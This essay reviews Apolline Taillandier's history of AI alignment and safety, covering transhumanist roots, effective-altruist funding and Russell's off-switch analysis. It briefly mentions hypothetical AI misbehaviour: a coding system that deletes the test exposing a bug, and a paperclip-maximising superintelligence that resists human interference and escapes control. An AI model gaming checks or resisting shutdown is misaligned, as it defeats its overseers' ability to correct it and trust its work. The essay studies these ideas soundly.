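# Apolline Taillandier on the history of AI alignment and AI safety

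## Who Taillandier is and how she studies AI safety

Apolline Taillandier is a political theorist and historian of political thought. She mainly studies transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. This research led to her work on AI safety, the field that tries to reduce harm from advanced AI, because the two movements share people and ideas. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the danger of machines far more capable than humans. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Duncan Bell and Taillandier treat transhumanism and AI safety as parts of one body of political thought.

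### The terms

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. For example, if a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug and it deletes the test that exposes the bug, alignment researchers would try to work out how to train a system that fixes the bug instead. AI safety is the wider field that includes alignment, and some of it involves no engineering. In 2023, for instance, the British government launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, a "start-up inside government" meant to build the state's own capacity in AI safety.

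*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses "AI safety" in this broad sense, including mathematical models of hypothetical superhuman systems, machine-learning techniques for alignment, and government policy on the most advanced models. The abstract of Taillandier's 2024 talk, *AI Safety: Knowledge and Ignorance on the Verge of Catastrophe*, defines it more narrowly as the goal of creating "provably beneficial" AI systems. On a strict reading, this definition excludes the Taskforce.

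People who work on AI don't agree on what "alignment" and "safety" mean either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the lack of consensus about which research topics belong to the field. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an AI researcher recalls another saying "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. So a historian who finds either word in an old document has to check what its author meant by it.

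AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. One example is a study of whether a recruitment program ranks women below equally qualified men. Someone could fairly call that a safety problem too, and Taillandier studies, among other things, where the line between AI ethics and AI safety falls.

The other terms come from outside computer science. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence or minds that run on computers. Some promote cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. The extreme example is an AI system that escapes control and kills everyone. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation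 recovered.

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In 2017 GiveWell, a charity evaluator within the movement, listed the Against Malaria Foundation among its top charities, on the grounds that bed nets reduce deaths from malaria at low cost. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh much more in present decisions than it does. A donor who moves money from bed nets to research on preventing extinction, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now, is reasoning as a longtermist. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and the difference matters a good deal for how AI safety got its money.

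### Career and writings

Taillandier trained in political theory at Sciences Po in Paris. Her 2015 master's thesis there was about transhumanism, particularly how its supporters justify eugenics. According to her University of Cambridge biography, she worked on her doctorate from 2016 to 2021 with a fellowship from the Max Planck Sciences Po Center. Jenny Andersson, who has written a history of futurology, supervised her. In 2018 she held a fellowship in the sociology department at Berkeley, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she interviewed some of the people she was writing about.

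Sciences Po awarded Taillandier her doctorate in June 2021. According to her September 2024 CV, she held a joint research fellowship at Cambridge and Bonn from 2021 to 2024. In Cambridge she was based at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the politics department and Newnham College, and in Bonn at the Center for Science and Thought. She plans to turn her thesis into a book, *In the Name of Posthumanity*, which she still listed as in preparation in 2024. She has also studied feminist ideas in computing.

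Five works bear on AI safety. "Posthuman", which recurs in them, means a being with capacities far beyond those of present humans.

- 2021: the thesis, *In the name of posthumanity*. Taillandier sets transhumanism within American and British liberal thought since the early 1960s, and follows its ideas of a posthuman future into policy analysis and machine learning.
- 2021: *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, in the journal *History and Theory*. She compares how supporters of cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence have imagined the passage to a posthuman world.
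- 2021: *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Futures*. She covers transhumanist visions from the utopian to the catastrophic, with the reduction of existential risk as one of them.
- 2024: *Cosmos-Politanism*, in *Perspectives on Politics*. She and Bell, a Cambridge professor of political thought, trace transhumanist plans for world order from British socialists of the 1920s to Bostrom.
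- 2025: the article with Neil Stephens and Samantha Vanderslott, in *Economy and Society*. They study how effective altruists decide what to fund, with AI safety as one of three cases.

The 2025 article is Taillandier's fullest published statement on AI safety, though it also covers tropical diseases and cultured meat. She has also written *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?* in the French journal *Multitudes*, but it is about transhumanism, gender and Silicon Valley's alliance with the Trump administration. Her CV lists no publication devoted to alignment, and no later one has turned up. Readers who want her history of alignment have to assemble it from these pieces and supply some of the connections themselves.

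### The talks

Her talks fill some of the gaps, though fewer than a reader might expect from their titles. She gave "Containing Superintelligence" at least four times. In the summer of 2019 she gave it twice in New York and once in Manchester, with the subtitle "Transhumanists and the Global Future of Democracy". By October 2021, when she presented it at the annual meeting of the Society for the Social Studies of Science, the subtitle had become "Governing Global Change through AI Safety". The change is decent evidence that her attention was moving from the transhumanists themselves to the field some of them had helped to start, but it doesn't show what she said about either.

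Taillandier gave a talk titled "What's Wrong with Longtermism?" at a graduate colloquium in Bonn in April 2023. In September 2024 she spoke on "Liberalism at the End of the World" at a conference of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where the audience likely included people who work on the risks whose history she writes. Her CV gives only the titles of these talks, so it doesn't show what she argued in either.

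Two talks are more useful. In July 2022 Taillandier presented "Effective Altruism as Technoscientific World-Making" to the French Political Science Association, and the 2025 article grew out of that paper. She gave the other talk, "AI Safety: Knowledge and Ignorance on the Verge of Catastrophe", at Essex in March 2024 and at Edinburgh in May. She states an argument in its abstract, which is public.

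She dates the construction of AI safety in the United States and Britain from the 2010s, drawing on interviews with AI safety experts and documents from philanthropy, machine learning and government. She traces their "boundary-work", the sociologists' term for efforts to define what counts as part of a science and who may speak for it. On her account, AI safety experts are redefining both AI research and ethics. She also traces how they produce "knowledge and ignorance" about AI progress, for example through forecasts of computing power or of what future systems will be able to do. A claim that nobody knows when some capability will arrive can be a reason to fund forecasting or to act early, much as a finding would be.

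She concludes that entrepreneurial insight and moral arguments are central to how people manage AI risk and to the scientific, economic and moral value they place on AI safety. This is a substantial claim, and an abstract has no room to defend it. The 2025 article provides evidence for the part about philanthropy, but there is much less published evidence for the part about forecasting.

### Reading a technical field as a historian

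Taillandier describes the method of her thesis as "contextualist". Historians of political thought who use this method read a text as a contribution to a debate of its time and ask whom its author was answering. For a technical field, this means asking where its concepts came from, which political disputes they reflect, and who gained authority by using them.

Bell and Taillandier find a position on government in the concept of existential risk, which looks like a neutral label for a class of disasters. In their reading of Bostrom's papers from 2002 onwards, extinction is a problem that markets will not solve, and preventing it can justify overriding a state's sovereignty. Most of the libertarian transhumanists of the 1990s had wanted to get rid of states altogether, so the concept already reflected one side of an older dispute when it entered AI safety. Philanthropists later drew on the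 authority of Bostrom's work when they argued for spending on AI risk.

In an earlier article, *Lectures et langages du transhumanisme* (2019), Taillandier looked at how transhumanist ideas get "contested and decontested". To decontest a word is to make one of its disputed meanings pass for the only one. "Safety" is a good candidate because hardly anyone is against it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* sets out two competing meanings. In conventional safety science, the word means keeping the risks of a technology in normal use below an acceptable threshold. In SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, it mainly means preventing mass casualties or huge financial damage, up to and including human extinction. If one of these becomes the accepted meaning, funders and legislators who want "safety" will go to the people who study that kind.

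None of this settles whether the field's claims about AI are true. Whether a system trained in a certain way will deceive its overseers is a question for experiments and theory, and the answer doesn't depend on who first asked it. A true claim can also gain an audience through money and good connections. Taillandier mostly keeps the truth of a claim separate from the history of its influence. She and her colleagues don't join some critics in taking effective altruism's turn towards AI as a sign that its reasoning has failed. They treat the internal disputes as evidence that effective altruists disagree about what is worth funding. Her prose is less neutral than her method, though. The 2025 article ends by describing a technology elite with ambitions "to remake the world in their own image".

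Other histories of the field depend on judgments about whether its ideas are true. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes the early warnings about AI as speculation and the 2000s as a period of more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory and Bayesian statistics. This account of progress holds only if the later reasoning really was better. Taillandier covers the same years but emphasises that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the problem, began in 2000 as a transhumanist project to prepare for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would supposedly exceed humans' ability to control or predict it. I see no factual conflict between the two accounts.

 
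A group can reason with great rigour towards an aim that it chose for other reasons.

She also chooses her evidence to suit her questions. Published papers show which arguments people made in public. To find out how they came to make them, she has used the archives of Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list of the 1990s, and interviewed people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021. Interviewees tend to make their reasons neater in hindsight, but the mailing list's messages from 1998 are still as their authors sent them.

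## The ideas of value, rationality and control that AI safety inherited

Transhumanists tend to give their movement a long past. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, starts with a desire for new capacities that is "as ancient as our species itself". Bell and Taillandier start in the 1920s. They accept that fantasies of human improvement are old, but think that evolutionary theory and genetics were needed to give them scientific authority. Dating the movement to the 1920s also raises the question of how its politics changed between its start among British socialists and its later backing by Silicon Valley billionaires. That question doesn't arise for an ancient desire, which has no particular politics.

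### From posthuman hopes to fear of extinction

The socialists were the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. In *Daedalus* (1924), Haldane predicted that scientists would grow embryos outside the womb and raise the intelligence of the species by choosing the parents. In 1929, Bernal went further and imagined replacing the body's organs with machinery and wiring separate brains together into one mind. Both men saw capitalism and the nation state as obstacles to such changes and hoped for a world government run by scientists. They also worried about human survival. Haldane feared that humanity would go "the way of the dodo" and saw selective breeding as one way to prevent it.

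After the Second World War, transhumanism became mostly liberal and increasingly American, and transhumanists began to see computers, as well as biology, as a means of transformation. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was UNESCO's first director-general, wanted a single world culture but rejected socialist planning. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurologist who renamed himself FM-2030, expected computer networks to make government unnecessary. Max More, who launched the libertarian "extropian" movement in the late 1980s, expected the market to make government unnecessary.

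Bostrom disagreed with More about government, partly because of the risk of extinction. In a 2002 paper he argued that humanity can learn from wars and natural disasters because some people survive them, but that a technology that kills everyone allows no second attempt. If so, somebody has to foresee the danger, and states have to act together before it arrives. Bell and Taillandier note that this reasoning can become conservative. In 2020 Bostrom and two colleagues argued that anyone who dislikes sudden shifts in wealth and power should value continuity as advanced AI arrives. This gave a transhumanist reasons to keep the existing order stable, whereas Haldane and Bernal had wanted science to sweep it away.

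The hope remained alongside the fear. Bostrom also counts lost potential as an existential catastrophe, so humanity would suffer one if it survived forever but never developed further. Making the posthuman future look more appealing also makes its loss look worse. A reader who shares none of Bostrom's hopes can still fear extinction, but is unlikely to rank it so far above every other disaster.

Taillandier's own writings sort the same material by its ideas of how history moves. In "Staring into the Singularity", she describes three posthuman futures: Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She connects them with three liberal ideas of who or what causes change: the free individual who remakes himself with technology, the market that orders scattered knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. She doesn't state in the abstract which future goes with which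 idea, but the order suggests that cryonics goes with the first, nanotechnology with the second and artificial superintelligence with the third. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* has a similar sequence of libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, in which the conservative one is apparently the reduction of existential risk.

The boldest claim is in the thesis, where Taillandier traces these futures into moral theory, policy analysis and even machine learning. *Cosmos-Politanism* offers good evidence for the first two but has very little about machine learning, since its subject is world order.

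Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He isn't one of the six thinkers around whom Bell and Taillandier build their article, but Taillandier and colleagues cite his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) in their 2025 article when they call the institute transhumanist. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 history by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, gives a fuller account of his ideas. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. He proposed a system whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would correct its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. The institute meant to build such a system itself, but Yudkowsky also expected the first AI that could rewrite itself to gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". So in 2001,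 a year before Bostrom's paper, one project already involved both the hope and the danger of advanced AI. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

### Value

Utilitarians judge an action by the total welfare it produces for everyone it affects. According to Bell and Taillandier, the institute that Bostrom directed at Oxford helped to bring this reasoning into transhumanism. Bostrom objected to undirected evolution because it causes enormous suffering, and he and his colleagues argued that present people have special obligations to bring about descendants of the highest moral capacity, whether biological or mechanical. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he counted the lives that a civilisation spread through space could support, treating value as a quantity, nearly all of which would be lost through extinction.

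A programmer who wants a machine to increase welfare has to specify what welfare is. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those improved wishes agree. This replaces the question of how much welfare there is with the questions of whose wishes count and how far to idealise them. Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement is enough. By 2014 Bostrom was warning that superintelligence could threaten the plurality of human values as well as human survival, and people in AI safety came to call this the value alignment problem. Bell and Taillandier cover the beginning and end of this history, and Burden and colleagues cover the middle. The connection between these parts is a reconstruction that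 Taillandier has not argued for in print.

In practice, most researchers settled for simple comparisons, which are much easier to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices as a score, which stands in for "human values", and training then pushes the language model towards high scores.

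In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment against a fixed list of questions to see how far this substitution has gone. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. The substitution matters because preferences and values can conflict. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette reveals a preference, but may value his health more. Li (2026) also questions the substitution in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*.

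These percentages need some care. The researchers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known papers on training models on human judgements, so it was always likely to include many papers that rely on preferences. The sample is also little guide to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who were not writing about that technique. In addition, the readers often disagreed. The researchers report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. Agreement was 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding about preferences is much firmer than the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static.

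A further objection, one of principle, is that some papers may not need to define values. One of the 94 papers, a 2023 study of how to supervise models stronger than their supervisors, states: "No need to solve human values". Its aim was to avoid catastrophe, and a system that doesn't deceive or overpower people might do that without any theory of the good life. If so, failing to define values is a fault in a paper that promises to align AI with humanity, but a much smaller one in a paper about preventing deception. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) does define value alignment, as a continuing process between people and machines that includes balancing the conflicting political demands of different groups.

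### Rationality

A machine with a measure of value still needs a rule for acting on it. The usual one is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action the agent could take and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standard. Σ means adding up the product of the two over all possible outcomes.

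Suppose a delivery robot chooses the route with the highest expected utility. A short route has a 90% chance of arriving early (utility 10) and a 10% chance of smashing the cargo (utility −50), so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. A longer route always delivers the cargo late (utility 6), so the robot takes that one. If the programmer forgot to include the cargo, and smashing it has utility 0, the short route scores 9 and the robot takes it. The robot is rational by this rule in both cases.

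Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* how AI came to use the rule. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, arguing that one should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, because what a sum of money is worth to someone depends on more than its size. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

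Economists built much of their modern theory on this work. When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, most of its founders defined intelligence as rationality, so a machine was more intelligent the better it was at choosing actions likely to further its goals. Russell calls this the "standard model". The axioms put no limit on what the agent may want. This is a strength in economics, because people are entitled to their own ends. But a machine has no ends until somebody supplies them, and Russell thinks it was a mistake to carry the definition over from people to machines.

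Taillandier does not cover this history. Her closest idea is the rational adding-up of interests over the long term, which looks similar to utility maximisation because both involve sums. But no transhumanist appears in the history from Aristotle to von Neumann, and AI researchers would have had the utility-maximising agent without Bostrom's work. The transhumanists contributed the scale on which they applied the rule. If U includes trillions of possible future people, even a small change in the probability of extinction can outweigh almost anything else.

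Smart and colleagues give much the same account of economics, but they want researchers to question utility maximisation, which they found, stated or implied, in 87% of the papers they examined. Russell wants to keep it. In his proposal, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, but it isn't given those preferences at the start and has to learn them from human behaviour. Burden and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether a superintelligent machine would maximise anything, since humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously do so.

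### Control

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published a warning about automation in *Science*. He wrote that if people start a machine they can't effectively interfere with later, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alan Turing had already said in a 1951 broadcast that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I.J. Good described a machine that could design better machines. He said it would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

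Bostrom applied Wiener's worry to Good's machine. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It has a reason to stop people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. In his view, more intelligence wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

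A reliable off switch is hard to build for a utility maximiser. If being switched off scores too low, the system resists, and if it scores too high, the system provokes people into pressing the switch. Russell and three colleagues found a partial solution in 2017. Suppose a robot is unsure about an action, which has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot lets its owner decide, and the owner allows only good actions, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by not interfering with the switch. The advantage of letting the owner decide disappears once the robot is certain what its owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner often chooses wrongly.

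This example has one owner. Wiener's "we" has the same gap, because the people who put a purpose into a machine may not be the ones who live with the result. Burden and colleagues define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so an AI system that follows a dictator's values would count as aligned.

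Bell and Taillandier make this point about Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level that might eventually be an AI system. Bostrom wrote that its makers could design it to serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction", but this gives no say to anyone who lacks one. In a later paper, he and his co-authors wanted institutions that choose the right experts and listen to them. Bell and Taillandier see this as continuing the thinking of Bernal, who expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead humanity, though in Bostrom's version the elite is eventually not human.

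The technical writers did consider the matter. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition was meant to represent all of humanity. Russell lists how to weigh different people's interests, including what to do about people with evil preferences, among the open problems, but he treats it as a problem of moral philosophy and social science about how a machine should decide. Even a perfect formula for combining preferences wouldn't settle the political question of who may build the machine, who may change its instructions and who can refuse to be governed by it. But democratic control of a machine also requires a machine that people can control. Wiener's problem and Bell and Taillandier's both need solving, and solving Wiener's makes the other more urgent.

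### Two rival histories

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone begin with the computing pioneers Turing and Good, then move to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the "singularity" mentioned human extinction, and then to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the machine-learning researchers who followed. Their account explains why people with no stake in transhumanism kept arriving at the problem of control, which Taillandier's history can't, and it shows how the arguments became more precise. It explains less well why the first institutes working on the problem were founded where they were. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone credit the publicity around *Superintelligence* and the success of neural networks with drawing in talent and money after 2014, but people were already working on the problem in 2000, and for those years Taillandier's transhumanists are the better explanation.

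Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offered a much more hostile history in 2024. They trace the pursuit of general AI to twentieth-century eugenics through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Dürr's *Transhumanism* lists six of them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism, and the seventh is longtermism. Torres holds that these movements share a vision of immortality, abundance and trillions of people living in space, and, in a passage quoted by Mindplex, that "the most straightforward way to realize this utopia is by building superintelligent AGI". This would explain why some of the people who fear general AI most have also wanted to build it.

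Bell and Taillandier supply a good deal of evidence for the eugenic part of Gebru and Torres's argument. Haldane and Huxley both advocated eugenics, and in 1973 Esfandiary proposed a world centre that would select among stem cells to improve the quality of newborn life. But their history also shows disagreements that the word "bundle" obscures. Haldane attacked the mainstream eugenicists for presenting class and racial inequality as biology, and Max More wanted to abolish the state, whereas Bostrom wanted it to regulate. The dates are also a problem for the argument, because Turing was predicting machines that would outstrip human thought in 1951, decades before anyone was an extropian or an effective altruist. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are explaining why rich companies pursue general AI now, not who first thought of it. They would then need evidence about the companies, where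 profit and scientific ambition are obvious competing motives.

Even if Gebru and Torres were entirely right, it wouldn't affect the argument about control. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and medical researchers rightly still use their methods to test drugs. Likewise, whether the off-switch calculation is sound depends on its assumptions.

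A claim's origins matter when little else supports it. If someone expected superintelligence soon only because a circle of transhumanists had always expected it, learning why they did should lower that person's confidence. Such history should lower confidence less in the problem of control, because Wiener reached that problem from automatic machinery and Russell from the textbook definition of a rational agent. Taillandier's account of who proposed the estimate of the far future's worth, and what they hoped for, matters most because that estimate has no comparable second source, at least in these histories.

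## How philanthropy helped to build the field

The field of AI safety had very little money in its first decade. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), the institute spent about $500,000 a year, and the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised in the year before the meeting. Between 2016 and 2023 a single funder, Open Philanthropy, directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus. Karnofsky was its chief executive when those grants began.

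Taillandier and colleagues try to explain this change in their 2025 article. They argue that effective altruists devise measures, categories and rankings to justify their donations ("philanthropic metric work") and use the donations to reshape technologies and whole fields of expertise ("technoscientific worldmaking"). In AI safety, the donations paid for a kind of expert who barely existed at the time.

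### Three causes compared

The article combines three studies that began separately. Vanderslott had interviewed 55 people about neglected tropical diseases, and Stephens had interviewed 76 about cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells). Taillandier had held 46 interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London from 2016 to 2021. For the joint article, Vanderslott added 5 interviews, Stephens added 20, and Taillandier added 15 on AI safety.

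In tropical disease, the donors mostly paid for more of what already worked, such as deworming pills. One interviewee called it "more like a supply line thing". The donors rarely worked with the scientists who study these diseases. In cultured meat, they got involved in the technology by founding companies and funding non-profits, but biomedical engineers already knew a good deal about growing tissue. In AI safety, the authors say, the movement saw its main challenge as producing the academic expertise itself.

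### Ranking causes

Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Coefficient Giving (2025), as Open Philanthropy has called itself since November 2025, still uses these criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is how much philanthropic money can add to progress, and neglectedness depends on how much of that money the cause already attracts. With suitable units, the three multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

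good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor favours small fields. A grant of $1 million doubles the resources of a field that spends $1 million a year, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that spends $1 billion.

Someone still has to decide what counts as neglected. Campaigners coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which got most of the money. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, recombined the two groups in a 2015 report, arguing that HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria were underfunded too. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical disease. This is a good example of metric work because, even if the arithmetic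 is sound, an outsider's choice of category has already changed which charities can win.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He took the same view in the 2011 interview. He agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would be "astronomically beneficial". But he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach, and he saw few impressive people endorsing its work.

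Taillandier and colleagues describe this as a refusal by Karnofsky to recommend a grant. That fairly summarizes his opinion, but the institute had told him that it had no immediate plans for more funding, so the practical question was what to tell its existing donors. They also cite the interview as a case of effective altruists relying on intuition. This fits less well, because Karnofsky told the institute that his intuitions "don't matter much because I know so little about artificial intelligence research". He was deferring to people who should have known more about the field, most of whom ignored the institute.

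In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he had assumed an important topic would have experts, and that if they stayed silent they probably had strong counterarguments. By 2012 he thought he had found the main counterargument, based on the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". For instance, a tool would work out the best route and show it to the driver, whereas an agent would drive the car. If future AI systems were tools, much of the institute's worry would no longer apply.

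He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues turned out to be uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss the questions. In 2014 his organisation began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk. Its staff talked to Stuart Russell at Berkeley (notes published by GiveWell, 2014) and to Tom Dietterich, an AI professor at Oregon State University (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014).

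Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, Russell agreed there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky noticed no AI researchers using the tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. Taillandier and colleagues cite the open letter that followed as one of his reasons, but Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He gave more weight to what he heard about the conference itself.

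He concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or the institute's staff. In 2011 he had counted the experts' silence against the institute, but if there were no experts, their silence was no evidence either way. It also meant that the cause was neglected, which counted in its favour. For a while he worried that the cause was no longer neglected, since the book, the letter and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk might have convinced other donors too. After another year of inquiry, in which he also came to expect transformative AI sooner, he called it an outstanding philanthropic opportunity.

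Some of this reasoning is strong, because Karnofsky gave up a view after a prediction it implied had failed. But a lack of experts should also make a donor less sure of a claim, because nobody is in a good position to find any mistake in it. Karnofsky also wrote that he had become more inclined to trust arguments that got attention within effective altruism. That removed part of the outside check he had relied on in 2011.

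### Hits and grants

The decision fitted a wider change in how Open Philanthropy gave. In an essay on "hits-based giving" that it published in 2016, Karnofsky said he was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. He expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, and compared this approach to venture capital. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given key individuals major weight in its decisions.

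This supports the paper's claim that effective altruists relied on "entrepreneurial intuition" when they judged AI safety, though "intuition" understates how much checking they did. Before its first grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Open Philanthropy organised a fairly extensive review of five of MIRI's best papers and results. It had "strong reservations" about the research but still gave $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date and hoped to double its research team again. Open Philanthropy granted another $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and $2,652,500 in 2019. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records a further $150,000 in 2018 for programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and retrain. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,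 and Open Philanthropy mostly distributes their money.

The best evidence for "worldmaking" is a grant to Berkeley. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. It said that an academic center could help in "establishing AI safety research as a field" and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic. This is almost exactly the aim that Taillandier and colleagues attribute to the funder.

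Their figures need a correction, however. Out of the $270 million, they report $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, $14 million for the institute and $211 million for the Berkeley center. The grant records show nothing like the last sum:

- $5,555,550 in 2016, which CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) also reports.
- $200,000 in 2019, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019).
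- $11,955,246 over five years, which Open Philanthropy describes as a renewal. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates it to January 2021.

These come to about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, to help the center. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) lists $403,890 for this, Good Ventures lists $1,126,160 for computing, and Open Philanthropy lists $500,000 for interns. These bring the total to only about $19.7 million. The list may be missing a few smaller grants, but they could hardly close a gap of over $190 million. The intended figure may have been $21.1 million, with the decimal point misplaced, though that is a guess.

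The error affects the argument because the published figures give one university center 78% of the money, which makes the funding look like a concentrated attempt to remake academic computer science. The center's corrected share is about 7%, less than OpenAI's. If the overall total is right, over $200 million went to recipients that the article doesn't name. The article's claim that philanthropists tried to build a field still holds, but the field was spread over many more places than the published figures suggest, and one of the biggest grants went to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI itself.

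### How much depends on one probability

Take an illustration with invented numbers. At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves 200 lives. Suppose that the same $1 million, spent on AI safety, would cut the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and that 10^16 future lives are at stake. The expected number of lives saved is then

10^16 × 10^−10 = 10^6,

or a million, which is 5,000 times as many as the bed nets save. Now make the assumed cut in risk 10,000 times smaller. The result falls to 10^16 × 10^−14 = 100 lives, and the bed nets win. The two options tie when the cut is 2 × 10^−14, or one in fifty trillion.

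Nobody can measure a probability like that, or tell it apart from one 10,000 times larger. The bed-net figure is also uncertain, but evidence can correct it. In 2012 Giving What We Can, another group in the movement, revised its estimate for deworming after learning of errors in the data behind it. No trial could correct the AI figure. One of the authors' interviewees, who gave mostly to malaria charities, said that big expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

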